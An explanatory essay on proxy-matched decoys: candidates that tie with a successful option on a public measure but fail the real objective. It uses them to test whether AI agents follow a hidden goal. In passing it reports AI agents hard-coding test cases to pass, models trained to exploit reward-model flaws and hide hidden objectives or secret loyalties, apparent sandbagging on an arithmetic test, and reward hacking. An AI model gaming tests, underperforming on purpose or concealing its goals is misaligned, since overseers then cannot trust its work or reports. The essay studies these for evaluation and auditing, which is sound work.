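# When a proxy-matched decoy can exist, and whether an agent must be able to recognise it

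## What a proxy-matched decoy is and what it can test

A proxy-matched decoy is an option that gets the same results on a public measure as a successful option but fails at the job. A tester can offer an agent both options and see which it picks, to learn whether anything besides the measure guides its choices.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software, for a function that determines whether a given year is a leap year. Four public tests run the function on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and the agent can choose between two patches. One applies the calendar rule: a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. The other lists the four test years with their correct answers and returns "no" for every other year. Both patches pass all four tests, but only the first gives the right answer for 2028. Cherep,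 Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar case, in which one agent hard-codes the failing cases, another repairs the underlying fault, and both get full marks on a metric that measures only whether all the tests pass.

A *candidate* is one of the options an agent may choose or design. Here each candidate is a patch, but in other settings it could be a molecule or a plan. The *visible features* of a candidate are the properties that the public measure reports, here a pass or a fail on each of the four years. The *public proxy* is the openly stated measure of quality, computed from the visible features alone. Here it is the number of tests passed. The *hidden objective* is the criterion of real success, here a right answer for every year. The decoy is used to test whether the agent follows this objective. It is hidden only in the sense that the proxy does not report it. The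 agent may know the objective, and most coding agents would guess this one from the function's name.

A *target* is a candidate that meets the hidden objective. A *proxy-matched decoy*, or decoy, has the same visible features as a target but fails the hidden objective. The patch with the rule is a target, and the patch with the list is its decoy. Both belong to the same *matching class*, the set of all candidates with the same values on the visible features. Any other patch that passes the same four tests also belongs to that class.

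The last term is the *agent's information*, which is everything the agent can use when it chooses. Here that includes the full text of both patches, whatever the agent knows about calendars, and any test it may run, such as calling each patch on 2028. The agent's information usually includes far more than the visible features. Both patches get four passes from the proxy, but an agent that reads the code also sees the list.

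Each candidate *c* has visible features *v(c)* and a hidden objective *H(c)*, which is 1 if the candidate succeeds and 0 if it fails. The public proxy is a function *g* of the visible features, so *P(c) = g(v(c))*. A target *t* and its decoy *d* satisfy *v(t) = v(d)*, *H(t) = 1* and *H(d) = 0*. Therefore *P(t) = P(d)* for any *g*, so the tester does not need to know how the proxy weighs the features.

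### Why the candidates must match

If the patch with the list had passed only two of the four tests, an agent's choice of the other patch would have told the tester very little, because that patch would have had both the higher score and the working function. Matching the scores removes the score as a reason to choose either patch, so an agent that follows only the proxy is indifferent between them in the decision-theoretic sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* describes one standard way to define preference from choices, in which an agent is indifferent between X and Y if, offered just those two, it would accept X and would also accept Y. If the agent instead takes the target again and again, something other than the proxy is influencing its choice, possibly the hidden objective.

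Other tests set the proxy and the objective against each other. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system learns a goal that agreed with the intended one during training but differs from it later. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies it with "distinguishing levels", game levels on which the two goals require different behaviour. In one game, a simulated mouse should find the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. The researchers also scored the trained mouse on reaching the corner, a reward they had never used in training, and concluded that it could still navigate but was pursuing the wrong goal. A conflict like this shows which goal wins, whereas a matched pair shows whether the objective affects the agent's choice at all when the proxy is equal for both options. That is a weaker finding, and it can be true of an agent that would sacrifice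 the objective for one extra point of score.

A small change to the matched pair can expose an agent that follows only the proxy. Economists and philosophers face a related problem when someone would accept either of two options, since that person may be indifferent or may find the two impossible to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the "small improvement argument", which is to repeat the choice with a small incentive added to one option. If the person now takes only that option, the observer may conclude that they were indifferent before. The method is contested because it assumes how the person values the incentive. That assumption is easier to defend with a public proxy, because an agent that follows only the proxy values a higher score by definition.

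So a tester can offer the matched pair, and then offer it again with the decoy's public score raised slightly. An agent that follows only the proxy shows no steady preference at first and then takes the decoy. An agent that consults the objective only to break ties takes the target at first and then switches to the decoy, while one that puts the objective first stays with the target both times. (The sweetened pair is no longer matched, and the candidate in it is no longer a decoy in the strict sense.)

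Cherep and colleagues say that a metric *M* fails to identify a property of agents if two agents can have the same value of *M* but differ in the property. Their remedy is to observe a further behaviour that differs whenever the property does. An agent that follows the proxy and an agent that follows the objective can both submit work with perfect public scores, so the scores do not identify which one an agent follows. The choice between target and decoy could be that further behaviour, provided that the two agents choose differently.

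### Why one choice proves little

An agent that is indifferent between the target and the decoy still has to pick one. If it picks at random, it takes the target half the time, so a single correct choice is only weak evidence that it prefers the target.

Fisher's *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956, reprinted from a 1935 chapter) works out how many correct answers a tester should require from a lady who claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. In one version, a coin toss decides how each of eight cups is prepared, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right. The same arithmetic applies to eight target-and-decoy pairs shown in random order. The chance of guessing seven or more correctly is 9 in 256, about 3.5%, which is within the conventional 5% limit. The chance of guessing six or more correctly is 37 in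 256, about 14%, so a score of six would prove little.

The tester needs eight different functions, each with its own rule and its own decoy, because language models often give the same answer when they get the same question twice. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that replaying 493 identical pairwise requests produced the same winner 98.6% of the time. Eight replays of the leap-year choice would therefore provide little more evidence than one.

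Chance is also easier to deal with than an unintended difference between the two groups. Fisher asks what would happen if all the cups with the milk poured first had sugar in them and the others had none. The lady could sort the cups by sweetness even if she couldn't taste the order of pouring, and she would get them either all right or all wrong. In his main design, with four cups of each kind, her probability of a perfect score without that ability would rise from 1 in 70 to 35 in 70. The same problem can arise with decoys. If every target in a series has tidy comments and no decoy does, an agent that prefers tidy comments will pick every target and appear to be pursuing the hidden objective.

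Stray differences of this kind matter more when the options are matched on the proxy, because a proxy-follower has nothing else to go by. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, measured the effect in an online shop, where AI agents compared two products and put one in the cart. Across 17 models and more than 80,000 trials, the researchers varied ratings, prices and short promotional messages. When both products had the same rating, price became the main influence on many of the models. With Llama 4 Maverick, the cheaper product's advantage rose from 30 percentage points to 93. When prices were also equal, viewing order significantly affected 13 of the 17 models, mostly in favour of the product seen second, though GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first by 93 points. Messages such as "This product is a best seller!" moved GPT-5's choices by 13 points in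 the unmatched condition and by 53 in the fully matched one. These effect sizes come from 2025 models and will not carry over to later ones, but it will still be true that when the main cues are matched, a steady preference may well come from a cue that nobody thought worth matching.

Order is the simplest of these to deal with. If a coin toss decides which candidate comes first, an agent that always takes the second one finds the target half the time, so its habit can't be mistaken for a preference. The habit can still hide a real preference, though. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments on whether language models favour text written by models. When Llama 3.1 70B judged product descriptions that it had written itself, position decided the verdict on 72% of the items. The model-written text won 63% of all the trials, but 83% of the items on which the verdict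 stayed the same in both orders. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is most pronounced when the options are close in quality. If that is right, the risk is greatest in decoy tests, which create that situation. A result near one half can thus mean either indifference or a real preference hidden by a strong habit, so a tester should show each pair in both orders and count the consistent verdicts separately.

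Fisher argued that it is impossible to make the cups alike in every respect except the one under test, so the experimenter should assign the treatments at random and leave the remaining differences to chance. This works only in part for decoys. A tester can randomise the order, the file names and the comments, but not which of two finished patches is correct, because correctness is a property of the patch itself. It may also bring other traits with it, as a list of answers looks different from a rule. The best available substitute is to use decoys that fail in different ways across the series, so that no single superficial trait marks them all.

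### Two uses of the test

In one use, the tester withholds a real goal, or leaves it out of the public measure, and checks whether the agent serves it anyway. The leap-year choice is one example. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is another. It lets coding agents work against visible tests, then runs withheld tests of what the written specification already required. In this use, a steady preference for the target is a good sign, because it suggests that the agent pursues what the user wanted and not just the score.

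In the other use, the tester wants to expose an undisclosed goal that the agent may hold. For example, a purchasing agent might have to choose between two suppliers with equal scores for price, quality and delivery, one of which has ties to a particular government. If the tester suspects the agent is secretly loyal to that government, the supplier with the ties is the target, because "real success" now means success by the agent's own standard. The comparison is the same as before, but a steady preference for the target is now a bad sign, because it suggests the agent has that loyalty.

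Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a goal in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They taught the model Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 invented flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and never to admit why, and it also exploited the other five. The model had been taught that reward models score all 52 behaviours highly, and nothing else connected them, so the researchers concluded that it was pursuing high scores as such. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this. The three with access to the training data found the objective, and the one without access did not.

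The study did not use matched pairs, but its check with the five held-out flaws follows the same reasoning as a decoy test, because it rules out the obvious explanation for the model's behaviour, in this case direct training on that behaviour. The study also shows why a tester might prefer watching a model's choices to asking it questions. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, have since built 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs, and the most helpful extra tool raised that to 58%. A decoy test does not require the model to confess, but the tester must already suspect a particular goal to build the target around, and the teams in the 2025 study had to begin without such a suspicion.

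An agent's choice can also be a misleading sign of its motive, because the agent may have thought it was doing as asked. Gerson and Aditya found this in an experiment where a model read in a file that it would not be deployed, and would have knowledge removed, if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. DeepSeek R1 scored at or below 50% in about 60% of runs, which looks like self-preservation. But the instructions also said that the developers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed. In its written reasoning, R1 often treated this as a request for a low score. Two rewordings that removed the ambiguity lowered the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%. Similarly, if anything in the purchasing agent's instructions hints that the user favours one country's firms, the agent may choose a supplier because it thinks the user wants it to.

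### The two questions

In the leap-year example, a decoy existed and the agent could recognise it by reading a few lines of code. Neither is guaranteed for other measures and agents. Given a public proxy and a hidden objective, can a decoy exist? If one does, must the agent be able to tell it from the target before the agent's choices show anything about what the agent follows?

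## When a decoy exists and when it cannot

Some target has a decoy if and only if the hidden objective is not a function of the visible features, which means that at least one matching class contains both a pass and a fail. If the visible features determine success in every case, no decoy can exist, however crude the public proxy is.

As before, *v(x)* denotes the visible features of a candidate *x*, and *H(x)* is the objective's verdict on it, either 1 or 0. The objective is a function of the visible features if some rule *f* satisfies *H(x) = f(v(x))* for every allowed candidate *x*.

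Suppose a target *t* has a decoy *d*, and suppose there were such a rule as well. The two candidates have the same features, so the rule would have to give them the same verdict:

1 = *H(t)* = *f(v(t))* = *f(v(d))* = *H(d)* = 0

This is impossible, so there is no such rule.

If no target has a decoy, then each matching class must hold only passes or only fails, because a class with one of each would supply a target and its decoy. The rule *f* is then a table that lists each class with the verdict its members share. Anyone who knows a candidate's features can look up its verdict in this table, so the objective is a function of the features.

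The same reasoning applies to each target separately. A target has a decoy if its own matching class contains a fail, and the other classes make no difference.

In the leap-year example, both the patch with the rule and the patch with the list pass all four public tests. Suppose instead that the function accepts only the years 1 to 9999 and that the public tests cover every one of them. A patch then gets a full score only if it gives the right answer for every year, which is the hidden objective, so no decoy is possible. Even a clumsy patch that listed the answers would be a target if it got a full score, because all 9,999 entries would have to be correct. If the tests leave out a single year, a decoy becomes possible again, because a patch can be wrong for that year alone and still pass.

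The condition for a decoy to exist does not depend on what information the agent has. An agent that reads the code may spot a decoy at once, and a decoy may exist that nobody can find. The condition also requires the features to be equal, but some real tests, including those in drug screening, accept features that are only close.

### Eight candidates

Suppose there are eight candidates, one for each combination of having or lacking three properties, *a*, *b* and *c*. The label 101 means that a candidate has *a* and *c* but lacks *b*, and the other labels work the same way. The public measure reports *a* and *b* but not *c*, so there are four matching classes, each with two candidates that differ only in *c*. The table gives the verdicts under three possible objectives.

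| Visible features | Candidates | "*a* and *b*" | "*a* and *c*" | "*b*, or both *a* and *c*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 000, 001 | fail, fail | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| *b* only | 010, 011 | fail, fail | fail, fail | pass, pass |
| *a* only | 100, 101 | fail, fail | fail, pass | fail, pass |
| *a* and *b* | 110, 111 | pass, pass | fail, pass | pass, pass |

With the objective "*a* and *b*", every class is uniform and there are no decoys. The candidates still differ in a property the measure does not report, but that property does not affect success.

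With "*a* and *c*", the targets are 101 and 111. Each shares its class with a candidate that lacks *c* and fails, so every target has a decoy.

The objective "*b*, or both *a* and *c*" has five targets: 010, 011, 101, 110 and 111. Four of them have *b*, which is visible and is enough for success. Only 101 has a decoy, which is 100, so a tester with this objective can build a matched pair in only one of the four classes. An agent's choice in that class is evidence about how it treats *c* when *b* is absent, but it gives no direct evidence about the four targets that have *b*.

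Suppose the measure also reports whether a candidate has exactly one of *a* and *c*. It still doesn't report *c* directly, but *c* can be worked out from *a* and the new feature. A candidate with *a* lacks *c* if the new feature is "yes" and has *c* if it is "no", and the reverse holds for a candidate without *a*. The three reported features now identify each candidate, so every matching class has one member and decoys are impossible for any objective defined on these eight candidates. A tester therefore can't establish that a decoy is possible just by checking that the crucial property is missing from the list of reported features, because those features may jointly determine it.

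Some extra features remove none of the decoys in the table. If the measure instead reports whether a candidate has at least one of *a* and *c*, the answer is "yes" for every candidate with *a*, whether or not it has *c*. All the decoys in the table and their targets have *a*, so every decoy remains. This feature reveals *c* only in candidates without *a*, where *c* makes no difference to any of the three objectives. Reporting whether a candidate has both *a* and *c* removes every decoy in the table, even though it leaves *c* unknown in candidates without *a*, because it reveals *c* in candidates with *a*, the only ones whose success can depend on *c*.

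Adding features to the measure can split a matching class but never merge two, so it can remove decoys but never create them. Dropping a feature merges classes and can only add decoys.

### Differences in value that are not failures

Many objectives are matters of degree, such as how tightly a molecule binds or how fast a program runs. A pass mark turns such a value into a pass or a fail, and whether decoys exist can depend on where the mark is set.

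Suppose the same eight candidates, with *a* and *b* visible, each have a value of 10*a* + *c*, where a property counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Candidates 100 and 101 match on the visible features but are worth 10 and 11, so the visible features do not determine value. With a pass mark of 10, though, both pass, and 000 and 001, worth 0 and 1, both fail. Success depends only on *a*, which is visible, so there are no decoys.

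If the mark rises to 11, a candidate needs both *a* and *c* to pass, and every target has a decoy. If it falls to 1, 001 and 011 have decoys, but the four targets with *a* do not. A matching class is mixed when its worst member is below the mark and its best member reaches it. Here that happens for marks above 0 and up to 1 or above 10 and up to 11, but never between 1 and 10.

A pass mark turns the graded version into a pass-or-fail one. If value is a function of the visible features, no pass mark admits a decoy, because matched candidates always have equal values. Otherwise, some matched candidates have unequal values, and setting the mark at the higher of two such values makes the other candidate a decoy. A tester should therefore fix the mark on other grounds before looking for decoys, since a mark chosen to produce them may separate candidates that nobody would call a success and a failure.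 If 100 has a value of 10, 101 has a value of 11 and the mark is 10, both pass. An agent's preference for 101 may still be interesting, but it is a preference for the better of two successes.

### The answer depends on which candidates are allowed

The rule *f* has to work for every allowed candidate, so whether a decoy exists can depend on which candidates are allowed. In the eight-candidate example, removing candidate 100 leaves the objective "*b*, or both *a* and *c*" with no decoys, although the objective and the measure are unchanged. Adding candidates can create decoys but never remove them.

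Suppose the objective is that a bar is gold all the way through, and the visible features are its weight and outer dimensions, which together give its density. If the only possible fake is lead, these features are enough to tell it from gold. VRXRF, a vendor of metal-testing equipment, lists densities of 19.32 grams per cubic centimetre for gold and 11.34 for lead, so a lead bar the size of a one-kilogram gold bar would weigh about 587 grams. In 2008 South Africa returned gilded steel bars that had come from Ethiopia's central bank. Steel is even lighter than lead. According to SafeHaven's *Tungsten as a Gold Substitute*, a steel bar the size of a standard 400-ounce gold bar would weigh 162.5 ounces.

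Tungsten is much harder to exclude. According to Popular Science's *How to make convincing fake-gold bars* (2008), very few metals are as dense as gold, and nearly all of them cost as much or more. Tungsten is the cheap exception that a private person can easily buy. The article exaggerates when it says the two densities are equal to three decimal places. *Pengukuran Ketulenan Emas Menggunakan Kaedah Ujian Tanpa Musnah* (Mohd Nor, Tamuri and colleagues, 2021), a Malaysian review of non-destructive gold tests, gives 19.30 for gold and 19.25 for tungsten. Even a solid tungsten bar would be only about 2.6 grams lighter than a kilogram gold bar of the same size. The review reports that the density instruments in use are accurate only to 0.1, twice the difference between the metals.

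Forgers have made such bars. *Gold bar with tungsten core found in UK* describes a one-kilogram bar bought by a scrap dealer's staff. It looked sound and had its original certificate, and a hand-held X-ray device gave its purity as 99.998%, but it was two grams underweight. The dealer had it cut, and The Blaze's *Tungsten filled gold bar found in U.K* (2012) quotes an estimate that 30–40% of its weight was tungsten. By the densities in the Malaysian review, a core of that size would make the bar only about one gram light, so some of the shortfall probably had another cause. The Blaze also mentions a 500-gram bar filled with tungsten, found at the refiner W.C. Heraeus about two years earlier. According to *Ultrasonic Probe and Display* from LBMA, the trade body for London's bullion market, inspectors have found tungsten inserts in a few small bars, but never in the large bars that central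 banks and the London market store.

The British bar was not quite a strict decoy, because its weight distinguished it from a genuine bar. Mohd Nor and colleagues conclude that an instrument accurate to 0.01 would be enough to detect tungsten. That seems optimistic, because the density of gold bars also varies. The review lists a Malaysian reference piece of 24-karat gold, 99.8% pure, with a density of 19.222, slightly below tungsten's. Some gold purer than this piece should have the same density as tungsten, 19.25. A tungsten bar thickly coated with that gold would weigh the same as a solid bar of it of the same size, however accurate the scale. If gold of that purity counts as gold under the objective, the coated bar is an exact decoy.

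Testing the surface would not expose the decoy. X-ray fluorescence, which the hand-held device uses, reaches only 10 to 50 thousandths of a millimetre into the metal, according to the review. If the coat is thicker than that, the device measures only the coat's purity, which is the same for both bars. Surface purity is therefore an extra feature that leaves the pair matched, like "at least one of *a* and *c*".

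Ultrasound can distinguish a tungsten-cored bar from a gold one. A probe on top of the bar sends a pulse down and times the echo from the bottom. VRXRF gives the speed of sound as about 3,240 metres per second in gold and 5,200 in tungsten, a ratio of about 1.6, though LBMA gives a factor of 2. In a gold bar one centimetre thick, the echo would return in about 6.2 millionths of a second. If tungsten made up half the thickness, it would return in about 5.0. The boundary between the metals can also send back an earlier echo. Once the measure includes these readings, a tungsten-cored bar no longer matches a gold one, and the features again determine whether a bar is gold, provided that the only possible fakes are lead, steel and tungsten.

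Popular Science names depleted uranium as the other cheap, dense metal, though it is radioactive and hard for individuals to get. Anyone who relies on weight, size and ultrasound has to check that material too, along with any others a forger might combine. Mohd Nor and colleagues note that ultrasound does not work on pieces smaller than the probe, so it may be unavailable for the smallest bars.

### Probability and infinitely many candidates

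The proof with the table of verdicts works even for infinitely many candidates. But when features vary continuously and candidates come from a probability distribution, mathematicians also want the rule *f* to be well behaved enough to calculate probabilities with. The *Doob–Dynkin lemma* provides this. *Latent Process Generator Matching* (2026) describes the lemma as characterising exactly which quantities are functions of an observed one.

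Someone who knows *v(x)* can answer any question about the features alone, such as "is the weight above 990 grams?" The events that such questions pick out form the *sigma-algebra generated by v*. An objective is *measurable* with respect to this sigma-algebra if every permitted question about the objective picks out an event in it. By the lemma, a real-valued objective is measurable in this sense if and only if it equals *f(v(x))* for some measurable function *f*. This holds for any countable number of features.

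With finitely many candidates, the events that the features can pick out are the unions of whole matching classes. "Pass" is one of these events when the set of targets includes all or none of each class, which is the condition for there to be no decoys. Taraldsen (2018), in *Optimal Learning from the Doob-Dynkin lemma*, proves a general version by much the same argument as above. He assigns to each value of the features the value of the objective that occurs with it, then shows that two different values of the objective cannot occur with the same features. The last step needs permitted questions that distinguish different values of the objective. Otherwise, as he notes, every objective would count as measurable, even when the only feature is a constant. For a pass-or-fail objective, the question "did it pass?" is enough.

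In this version the rule is defined only for feature values that some candidate has, which is one reason the set of candidates matters so much. A rule that works for gold and lead has no entry for combinations of weight and size that neither metal can have, and it may have the wrong entry for those that tungsten shares with gold.

*Conditional entropy* measures how much uncertainty about success remains, on average, for someone who knows the features. If a fraction *p* of a matching class passes, the uncertainty within the class, in bits, is

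*h(p)* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

*h(p)* is 0 when all members of a class pass or all fail, and 1 when half pass. The conditional entropy is the average of *h(p)* over the classes, weighted by each class's probability. If the eight candidates are equally likely, each of the four classes has probability 1/4. The objective "*a* and *b*" has no mixed classes, so its conditional entropy is 0. "*a* and *c*" has two evenly mixed classes, which gives 2 × 1/4 × 1 = 0.5 bits. "*b*, or both *a* and *c*" has one evenly mixed class, which gives 0.25 bits. Two of the eight candidates pass under each of the first two objectives, so the uncertainty before the features are known is about 0.81 bits for both. Knowing *a* and *b* removes all of that uncertainty for the first objective and less than half for the second.

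Many targets can have decoys even when the conditional entropy is small. If a single matching class contains 999,999 candidates that pass and one that fails, all equally likely, the entropy is about 0.00002 bits, yet the failing candidate is a decoy for every target.

When there are infinitely many candidates, decoys can exist even if the conditional entropy is zero. Suppose each candidate has a visible length, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a hidden mark that is either red or blue. A candidate passes if its length is below 1/2, except that a candidate of length exactly 1/4 must also have a red mark. At that length, a red candidate is a target and a blue one is its decoy. The probability of drawing exactly 1/4 is zero, so the exception adds nothing to the entropy. Statements about conditional probability generally allow for such exceptions. Taraldsen proves a form of the lemma in which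 *f* is unique only up to cases of probability zero.

A tester who draws candidates at random can ignore such exceptions, because the draw will almost surely never produce one. But they matter when somebody designs the candidates, since a designer can choose a length of 1/4. If the set of candidates is finite and each has some chance of being drawn, the two standards agree, and zero conditional entropy means there are no decoys.

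### Supervenience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) defines one set of properties as *supervening* on another if no two things can differ in the first without also differing in the second. So there are no decoys when the hidden objective supervenes on the visible features among the allowed candidates.

The entry's main illustration is a matched pair, El Greco's *A View of Toledo* and a forgery that copies it down to the last molecule. The forgery has the same shape, weight and arrangement of colours as the original because those properties supervene on the physical make-up of the canvas, but having been painted by El Greco does not. If the objective is to own a genuine El Greco, the forgery is a decoy even when the visible features include every physical detail of the painting. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example, a counterfeit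 dollar with the same pattern of ink as a real one. Being a dollar supervenes only on a wider set of facts, including who printed the note and where, so a measure that covered the note's origin as well as its ink would separate the two.

How strong the word "cannot" is in the definition depends on which candidates are allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, the Wiedemann–Franz law ties a metal's electrical conductivity to its thermal conductivity. Suppose we measure only how well a metal conducts heat, and the objective is for it to conduct electricity above a certain level. If the law holds strictly, no real metal can be a decoy, but a metal that breaks the law is still logically conceivable. The same entry describes a more famous dispute about "zombies", imagined beings that are physically identical to conscious people but have no experiences. A zombie is a decoy for a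 conscious person, matched on every physical feature. Most philosophers agree that the laws of nature rule zombies out, but they disagree about whether zombies are possible in some wider sense, and so about which candidates to allow.

Jaegwon Kim, a philosopher of mind, distinguished two versions of supervenience. *Weak* supervenience says that things alike in their base properties are alike in the others if they belong to the same possible world. *Strong* supervenience says this holds even if they belong to different worlds. Suppose, with vaults standing in for worlds, that every bar of a certain size and weight in one vault is gold, and every bar of that size and weight in another has a tungsten core. Neither vault has both kinds of bar in that size and weight, so a tester confined to one vault would find no decoy, but a tester who can compare bars from both would find one. Finding no decoy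 in one batch of candidates therefore does not guarantee that a pool of several batches has none.

Supervenience claims do not explain why they hold, and some hold trivially. The entry notes that the property of being both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo supervenes on being dusty, because nothing can have the first property and so no two things can differ in it. Likewise, there are no decoys when no candidate can meet the objective, because there are no targets, or when every candidate meets it, because there are no failures. A property also supervenes on its negation. If success means lacking *a* and the measure reports whether a candidate has *a*, the features determine whether each candidate succeeds, so there are no decoys. This is true even if the proxy awards a point for having *a* and so ranks every failure above every success. The absence of decoys is therefore not evidence that the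 proxy is good.

### Padoa's method

Logicians have long used matched pairs to prove that one term cannot be defined from others. Alessandro Padoa presented the method in Paris in 1900. To show that a theory's other terms do not define the term *R*, a logician finds two interpretations of the theory that agree on everything except *R*. A definition could use only the terms on which the interpretations agree, so it would have to give *R* the same meaning in both. This is the first half of the proof about decoys, with interpretations as the candidates, the other terms as the visible features and the meaning of *R* as the objective.

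The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives an example from the theory of abelian groups, which are systems with a zero, an addition and a negative for every element, obeying the familiar rules of arithmetic. Addition and zero together define the negative, since −*a* is the element that gives 0 when added to *a*. But zero and the negatives cannot define addition, because two groups can share them and still have different additions. We can build one such pair from the integers. In the first group, addition is the usual one. In the second, we add two numbers by replacing any 1 with −1 and any −1 with 1, adding as usual, and making the same replacement in the result. Zero and the negative of each number are the same in both groups, but in the second, 1 plus 1 is −2, because the two 1s become −1s, whose ordinary sum is −2, and the final replacement leaves −2 unchanged.

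Padoa also claimed the converse, that if there is no such pair, a definition must exist. Hodges (2007), in *Tarski on Padoa's method*, explains that this is false in general. His counterexample uses a strong (second-order) version of arithmetic whose axioms completely fix the structure of the natural numbers. There are more sets of natural numbers than formulas, so some set has no formula that defines it. He adds a new term *R* for that set, and one axiom for each number stating whether the number belongs to it. Any two interpretations of the theory that agree about everything else now agree about *R*, so there is no matched pair, yet no formula defines *R*. Evert Beth proved in 1953 that Padoa's claim does hold in first-order logic, where variables range over individual objects but not over sets of them.

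The condition for decoys holds in both directions because it requires less than a definition, only that a rule from features to verdicts exists. That rule could be an infinite table that nobody could write down or compute. For example, the full text and input of an ordinary computer program that uses no randomness determine whether it eventually stops. If the visible features include both, there can be no decoy, since two programs with the same text and input either both stop or both run for ever. Yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can work out in every case whether a program stops.

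## Why correlation, tied scores and exploitable rewards are different questions

A proxy admits a decoy when some matching class contains both a pass and a fail. Correlation doesn't determine whether this happens, because a proxy can admit a decoy despite correlating almost perfectly with the hidden objective, or admit none with zero correlation. Researchers who study proxies also ask different questions, such as whether candidates tie on a total score, whether an agent can raise the proxy while lowering real value, how much harm an incomplete proxy does, and whether the evidence is enough to identify the objective.

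### Correlation

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Suppose each candidate has one visible value *x*, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the objective is *x*². Candidates with −1 or 1 pass, and those with 0 fail. The correlation is zero if the covariance is zero, and the covariance is the average of *x* times *x*² minus the product of their separate averages:

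E[*x* · *x*²] − E[*x*] · E[*x*²] = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0

But anyone who knows *x* knows the verdict, so there is no decoy. The same can happen whenever the middle of a range is best, as with a drug dose that can be too low or too high.

Now suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates, of which 500 meet the objective. The measure reports a single feature, "pass" or "fail", and agrees with the objective on all but one candidate, a failure that it marks as a pass. The correlation is about 0.998, but that one candidate is a decoy for all 500 targets. If the measure instead makes its one mistake by marking a target as a fail, the correlation is the same, but that target has 500 decoys and the other 499 targets have none.

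A measure that agrees with the objective on 999 of 1,000 candidates may still not correlate highly with it. If only one candidate meets the objective, and the measure passes that candidate and one other, the correlation is about 0.71. Only a perfect correlation, 1 or −1, rules out decoys, because the objective is then a straight-line function of the visible value among candidates with a nonzero chance of being drawn.

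Correlation also depends on how often each candidate turns up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this dependence into its definition of a proxy, which must correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under some "base policy", such as ordinary human driving. In the paper's traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars help to regulate the flow. The true reward is a shorter total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when the cars drive much as people do. Training the cars to maximise average speed broke the correlation and made commutes worse than under the base policy.

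Their definition allows this because the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. A designer can take a decoy, like the one of length exactly 1/4, from those situations, even though it adds nothing to the correlation.

### Tied scores

Many public measures add several features into one total. Two candidates can have the same total with different features, so a tie on the total is a weaker match than a tie on every feature.

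*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. In one version, cleaning these rooms is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the proxy awards one point per room. Suppose the measure includes the list of cleaned rooms as well as the total score, and the owner counts any work worth at least 3 as a success. Cleaning only the attic scores one point, the same as cleaning only the kitchen, but only the kitchen counts as a success, so cleaning only the attic is a score-matched decoy. There are no feature-matched decoys, because the list of cleaned rooms determines what the work is worth.

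If an agent picks the kitchen over the attic, the tester learns that the agent does not follow the bare count. But the agent may still rely only on the measure, giving the reported rooms different weights, and only a feature-matched pair can rule that out.

If the measure reports only the count, the count is the only visible feature, and cleaning the attic becomes fully a proxy-matched decoy. A tester therefore has to determine what the measure reports before trying to match anything.

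The two kinds of tie also need different fixes. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, distinguishes a proxy that has the right features but too simple a formula from a "subset proxy", which leaves some features out. Better weights would separate the kitchen from the attic, but separating a feature-matched pair would require measuring another feature.

### Exploitable rewards

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They work with *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions, and *reward functions*, which assign a number to each action in each situation. The value *J*(π) of a policy π is the total reward it can expect. (Later rewards may count for less.) Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

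*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

Two reward functions are *hackable* if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy value *J*₁ and lowers the true value *J*₂. If no two policies are related in this way, the reward functions are *unhackable*. The proxy value must strictly rise and the true value must strictly fall, so a tie in either does not count as hacking.

Suppose the robot's owner now values all three rooms equally, so the true rewards are 1, 1, 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic (1, 0, 0), the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but less true reward (1 versus 2).

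If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom (1, 1, 0), the pair is unhackable. To raise the proxy, the robot must clean more of those two rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true value. It can lose at most 1 by neglecting the kitchen, so the true value never falls.

But the proxy gives a score of 2 both for cleaning the attic and bedroom and for cleaning all three rooms, while the true values are 2 and 3. If the owner counts only a fully clean house as a success, the two-room job is a decoy for the three-room job, because the visible features (whether the attic and the bedroom are clean) are the same for both. The proxy doesn't reward the robot for doing worse, but it also doesn't reward cleaning the kitchen, so an unhackable proxy can have an inferior match.

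A proxy can also be hackable without having any feature-matched decoys. Suppose the true rewards for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 3. The room count ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (two points, worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (one point, worth 3). If the measure also records which rooms are clean, candidates with the same features always have the same value.

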